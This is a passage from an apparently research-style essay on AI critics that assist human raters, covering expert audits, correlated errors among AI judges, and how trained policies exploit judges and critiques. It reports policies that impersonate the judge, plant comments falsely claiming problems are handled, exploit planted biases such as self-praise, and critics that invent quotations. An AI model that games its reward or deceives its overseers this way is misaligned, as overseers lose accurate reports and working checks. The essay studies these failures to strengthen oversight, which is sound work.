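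Many faults came from something the expert left unstated. One question in another test asked for the energy of a system of interacting spins without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, although the results differ by a factor of four. A physicist who always works with one convention may not notice that the question is ambiguous. If a developer sends an answer that uses the other convention to a second physicist with the same habit, both physicists may confidently reject it even though it is correct.

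In these two projects, people looked again when the model's answer conflicted with the answer key, so an error that the model shared with the key would not have prompted a review. When the physicists audited CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, they checked every question regardless of the model's answer and found faults in 30. In the original scoring, GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every attempt on only 14 of the 50. If the physicists had reviewed only those 14, choosing questions as they did for the exam, they would have missed at least 16 of the 30 faulty questions. Random audits are therefore as useful for checking experts' labels as for checking those of ordinary raters.

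### Should the expert see the critique first?

The physics cases are a good reason to show experts the AI's work at some point, since it exposed errors they had missed on their own. But experts also misjudge AI advice, as they did in the studies of radiologists and teachers. The order of the material can matter too. When Xu and colleagues showed lay people the AI's two most likely answers, participants tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right.

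In most reviews, the expert should therefore give a first label before reading the critique, as ordinary raters can, and revise it afterward if necessary. The first label is especially valuable in a random audit because it is the only one that doesn't depend on what the critic noticed.

This order takes longer. In the study of research proposals, researchers spent 90 minutes judging each group of five questions alone and another 60 minutes on discussion. For a contract of several thousand pages, reading everything before seeing the critique would defeat the critique's purpose. The developer could instead point the expert to the disputed passage and reveal the critic's objection only after the expert has recorded a judgment. The expert could still notice a different flaw in that passage, but not one elsewhere in the document.

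## What does the assistant miss or invent, and can a policy exploit it?

Critiques direct raters and experts to particular parts of an answer, so everyone may miss a flaw that the critic leaves out. Sometimes the critic cannot detect any problem, and sometimes it can detect that an answer is probably bad but cannot identify the flaw.

### Recognizing a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues measured the difference between these two abilities. They trained a single model to write answers, estimate the probability that an answer has a flaw, and write critiques. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers compared two ways of picking the better one. The first method picked the answer that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the second, someone checked how serious and how valid one critique of each answer was, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism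 won.

If a model's estimates pick better answers than its critiques do, the model has information about quality that the critiques leave out. With summaries, where people did the checking, the estimates did pick better answers, and the gap was about the same size for small and large models.

Results were mixed on synthetic tasks, where a program could check both answers and critiques. The estimates did better than the critiques on logic puzzles in which the model had to make every clause of a formula true, but worse on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

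The method favors critiques because a person or program discards the invalid ones, while nothing filters the estimates. The gap on summaries may therefore be larger than it looks, though some of it may be unrelated to particular flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognize a writer's style and predict flaws because that writer's summaries tend to have them. A critique could not usefully report that prediction, because the model would not have found a flaw in the summary at hand.

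People who saw eight critiques of each summary picked better answers than people who saw one, but their choices still seemed to fall short of the model's estimates.

Raters see the model's written critique but not its estimate of how likely an answer is to be flawed. If the model estimates a 90% chance that a summary is flawed but its critique mentions only an awkward phrase, the rater will probably dismiss the critique and approve the summary. Showing raters the estimate would give them a verdict without evidence, and in the fact-checking experiment such verdicts made raters less accurate whenever the AI was wrong. It would be safer to send an answer to an expert when the model estimates a high chance of a flaw but its critique includes nothing serious.

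### Flaws that do not fit the critic's training

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which works well for a wrong line of code, but some bugs have no single location. For example, one part of a program might save times in the user's time zone, while another, 300 lines later, compares them with times in Greenwich. Each part is correct by itself. McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short programs and did not study bugs spread over many lines. A critic could describe the mismatch, but the rater would have to check both places to confirm it, so raters may accept fewer of these critiques.

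Critics also learn from the judgments of the raters they are supposed to help. Suppose a critic sometimes reports a real bug that appears only when two users save a file at the same moment. If four out of five raters think the critic invented the bug, the comment gets a low score, and training makes the critic less likely to report a kind of bug that raters badly need help with.

The critic is limited by what raters can verify, but that usually goes well beyond what they notice unaided. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody knows about. People labeling code as secure or insecure would never mark it, so a model trained on their labels would not learn to avoid it. But a critic trained to write comments that people find valid might describe the hole, and people could then check the description.

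### When the critic shares the policy's mistakes

A policy may call a nonexistent library function because its name resembles many real ones in the training data. A critic built from the same model was trained on the same data, so it may accept the call for the same reason. If the rater doesn't know the library, this is a shared blind spot, an error that both the rater and the assistant miss.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested AI judges that had to rely on their own answers to decide whether other models were right. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. This happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

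Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect with nine judges and 39 other models. The models answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once by choosing from a list of options and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar two models were:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

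Here $c_{\text{observed}}$ is the probability that both models choose the same option, and $c_{\text{expected}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each right 90% of the time on questions with ten options would agree on about 81% by chance. If they actually agree on 90.5%, $\kappa$ is about 0.5. This correction is needed because two accurate models often agree simply because both are right.

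The judges then marked the free-form answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models also tend to resemble accurate judges. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

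Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. Newer evidence points the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the standard formula, those judges are worth

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

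Not every shared "error" is a mistake by the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and decision models, a different kind of AI judge, tended to disagree with human labels on the same items. Shared training data could explain this, but so could unwritten conventions that only the raters knew, or disagreement among the raters.

These studies measured the judges' verdicts, not whether their critiques helped anyone. Still, a critic that approves a wrong answer presumably won't explain what is wrong with it.

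### What false alarms teach the reward model

Critics also report flaws that don't exist, as CriticGPT often did. How much these false reports damage the reward model depends heavily on whether they affect answers at random or repeatedly affect the same kind of answer.

Suppose raters without a critic split evenly between two sound answers, one using a common method and the other an unusual one. When a critic raises a false alarm about one answer, they believe it 20% of the time, as in the simple model above, and choose the other answer. If the critic raises false alarms on 30% of answers regardless of method, both answers lose equally often and the reward model should score them the same.

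Now suppose the critic raises just as many false alarms, but all of them on the unusual method. It then falsely accuses 60% of the unusual answers and none of the common ones. The share of raters who prefer the common method is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + (1 - 0.6 \times 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.56$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this makes the common method's reward 0.24 higher than the unusual one's. With perfect optimization and a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1, the policy's odds of using the common method instead of the unusual one grow about elevenfold, although both methods are sound. Because the reward model is not given the critiques, it may also penalize unusual answers that the critic would have accepted.

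Random false alarms still do some harm. When one answer is really better, they narrow its lead, much as random label flips do.

False alarms may be consistent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A critic that gets a problem wrong may flag a correct solution as an error. As the policy improves, more of the false alarms could therefore fall on answers that are better than the critic's own. This is a prediction, since the study did not train a policy on the judges' verdicts. A developer could test it by comparing false-alarm rates on common and unusual solutions known to be correct.

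### How a policy could exploit assisted labels

A policy can exploit the critiques without seeing them or planning anything, as long as training makes highly rewarded answers more common. This could happen as follows.

1. The critic reliably names some flaws and seldom names others. Raters reject answers with the named flaws and approve many of the rest.
2. The reward model learns to lower the score only for the flaws that raters rejected.
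3. The policy writes fewer of those. The flaws the critic misses stay, and become more common if they make an answer look better.
4. When the critic does name a flaw, some answers make the criticism look weak. A comment in the code might falsely state that another function already handles the problem. If raters believe it, these answers also earn a high reward.
5. In the next round, the critic reads the changed answers and misses a larger share of their flaws.

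A critic could become much less useful if training mostly removes the flaws it is good at catching. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain flaw A and another 100 contain flaw B. The critic catches 90% of the A flaws and 10% of the B flaws, or half of all flaws. If training removes nine-tenths of the A flaws and none of the B flaws, the critic catches 19 of the remaining 110, or 17%. A developer who measured the critic only before training would still think it caught half.

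Relabeling would still help, because the policy would produce 90 fewer flaws per 1,000 answers. But if flaw B raises an answer's reward, B flaws may become more common and cancel the gain.

No experiment has followed all five steps with a critic and human raters, but several have shown parts of the process with AI judges that score answers directly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closest to the first three steps in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small policy on medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and three frontier models independently checked the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of the policy's newly earned credits that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

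With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, with no upward trend. But it made the same kinds of errors as the weaker judge. For instance, both gave full credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion.

The policy trained with the stronger judge also got worse in ways that the rubric barely covered. When the three frontier models compared medical answers using the rubric, they picked the trained policy's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they picked the original model's on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

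A critic can raise objections that no rubric lists, so it may miss less. The final comparisons also relied on AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. Even so, their results are good evidence that a policy can improve on the qualities a judge checks while getting worse on others.

Critics with a consistent bias could cause a related problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added such biases to an AI judge. The judge gave a bonus to answers that used certain words, blessed the user, praised themselves or followed a particular format. They tested each bias on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

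In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to collect the bonus, starting between training steps 68 and 478. On both datasets, it started earlier when the rewarded feature had been more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the other two cases, it did not exploit the bias, perhaps because the feature was too rare for the policy to discover during training. Exploiting a bias could lower performance. After training on the health dataset with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 without the bonus.

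The evidence for relabeling is indirect, since the bonus was added directly to the reward. With relabeling, a critic's bias reaches the policy only if raters accept the biased claims and the reward model then learns the bias from their labels. These extra steps could weaken the bias but might not remove it.

### The experiment that is still missing

McAleese and colleagues wrote that an ideal test would compare two final policies, one trained on labels from raters who saw critiques and one on labels from raters who didn't. They didn't run it because it was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but cautioned that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance." No later experiment with human raters seems to have settled whether labels made with critiques produce a better policy.

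Saunders and colleagues had earlier run a check that took much less work and didn't involve training a policy. They generated several summaries and selected the best according to critiques that people had checked. Choosing from four summaries gave better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight may have been worse than choosing from four. The results were noisy, so this is at most a hint that critiques stop helping when the selection is too strong.

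Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran the closest later test of a trained policy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one condition, and in the other it also read a critique written by the same policy model. It voted eight times on each solution. If the judge voted "correct" six times, the solution earned a reward of 0.75 and the critique earned 0.25. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

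Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the policy largely kept its accuracy. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers.

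The critic helped more than the small difference in peak accuracy suggests. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and might keep training well past that point. In this experiment, doing so reduced accuracy much less with the critic than without it.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with a fixed critic worked no better than training without one, or worked worse. A developer who relabels with the same critic for several rounds may run into the same problem, although human raters can notice things that the critic misses. In runs without a critic, the researchers also tried having the judge compare two solutions, as raters usually do. The policy exploited the judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

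When critiques had no length limit, training made the critic write longer and longer ones, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favored long text. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limit, the trained critic rarely confirmed that a solution was correct, and it objected to ambiguous wording in the problem. Telling it to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because objections earned more reward.

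These behaviors got worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the policy had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. When the policy could reply, it used bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic. This partly supports step 4 above, since the policy was learning to make criticism less convincing. A human rater could catch an invented quotation by checking the solution, but might not check every time.

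Kenton and colleagues describe related work by Wells and others in which a critic also learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections while the policy's accuracy rose. Together, these experiments suggest that a critic can slow exploitation, but that rewarding it for persuading the judge encourages false alarms.

To test relabeling itself, a developer would train two copies of the same policy, one on labels made with critiques and one on labels made without them, spending the same amount on labels for each. After several rounds, experts who had not seen the critiques would judge the final answers. The developer should count flaws that critiques rarely mention separately from those they often mention, because an overall average could hide a shift from one kind to the other.

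### What could make exploitation harder

**A critic from another family** should share fewer of the policy's mistakes, but the difference may be modest. Suppose two critics each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss 9%. If the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found also applies to missed flaws, both miss

$$0.3^2 + 0.21 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \approx 13\%$$

That is still less than half of what one critic misses, so adding a second critic is worthwhile, but replacing the first is a harder decision. A critic built from the policy has learned the same things as the policy, so it may be able to report a flaw that an outside critic doesn't know enough to find. Saunders and colleagues trained one model as both policy and critic partly for this reason. The experiment by Elasky and colleagues suggests that a critic from any family is unlikely to help if it judges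 answers less accurately than the rater does alone.

**Retraining the critic on newly found misses** is the most direct remedy. In the calculation above, it could restore much of the critic's value by teaching it to identify flaw B. But someone has to find the misses first, for instance through random expert audits.

Even then, it may be easier to teach a model to recognize a flaw than to explain it. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model with the correct answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. A developer should therefore check whether raters catch more flaws with the new critic, not only whether the critic scores better by itself.

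**Critiques of critiques** might help raters judge a doubtful claim. In 2025 experiments on recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues first tested the idea only with people. One group answered multiple-choice questions, a second read two of the answers and gave their own verdict, and a third read two of those verdicts and decided again. The questions came in sets of 64. The researchers compared the final decisions with majority votes that took similar effort.

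| Questions | Majority vote on answers | Majority vote on critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The extra level never did worse than a vote on the ordinary critiques, but it gained at most four percentage points, or about three questions.

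There was no clear benefit when AI wrote the critiques. In the three cases described earlier, people did slightly worse when they also saw AI critiques of the critiques. In the fourth case, which used English questions and the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 67.2% with only the AI's answers, 64.1% with critiques and 71.9% with critiques of the critiques. Across all four cases, accuracy averaged 62.1%, 64.5% and 64.1%, respectively.

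Adding levels of critique also seems unlikely to help much with flaws that all the critics miss. Wen and colleagues had two small AI models critique pairs of critiques. When both critiques were wrong, the models reached the right answer only 4.8% and 1.6% of the time. Newer models may recover more often than these older ones, but a person or model at some level still has to notice the flaw independently.

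The developer can collect a share of labels without the critic and compare them with the assisted ones. The developer should keep these labels out of training, since they would pull the reward model back toward the errors that unassisted raters make.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a similar check for AI judges. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family scored the same answers. A growing gap between their scores was the warning sign, while a constant gap was not a problem because one judge could be consistently stricter than the other. Assisted and unassisted raters will also differ from the start, so the developer should look for a difference that changes from round to round.

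If assisted raters reject many more answers than unassisted raters do, the critic may be exposing flaws that unassisted raters miss or raising more false alarms. An expert can examine a sample to find out which. If assisted raters approve answers that unassisted raters reject, the critic may be distracting them from flaws they would otherwise have seen.

But the two groups will agree about an exploit that neither can detect. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the policy exploited a judge even though the judge reasoned before scoring. The policy's answers also fooled the separate judge that the researchers used as a check. Unassisted labels therefore cannot replace seeded errors and random expert audits.

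The developer can also look for changes in the policy without deciding whether its answers are good. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics from six training runs in which the policy had exploited a planted bias, but did not tell it what the bias was. By comparing early answers with late ones, the agent placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate in five runs and within 82 steps in the sixth. Each run had only one planted bias, so a real policy that exploited several at once might be harder to diagnose. Still, an expert who saw a sudden rise in self-praise, or in code comments claiming that everything is safe, would know what to examine even if every rater had approved the answers.
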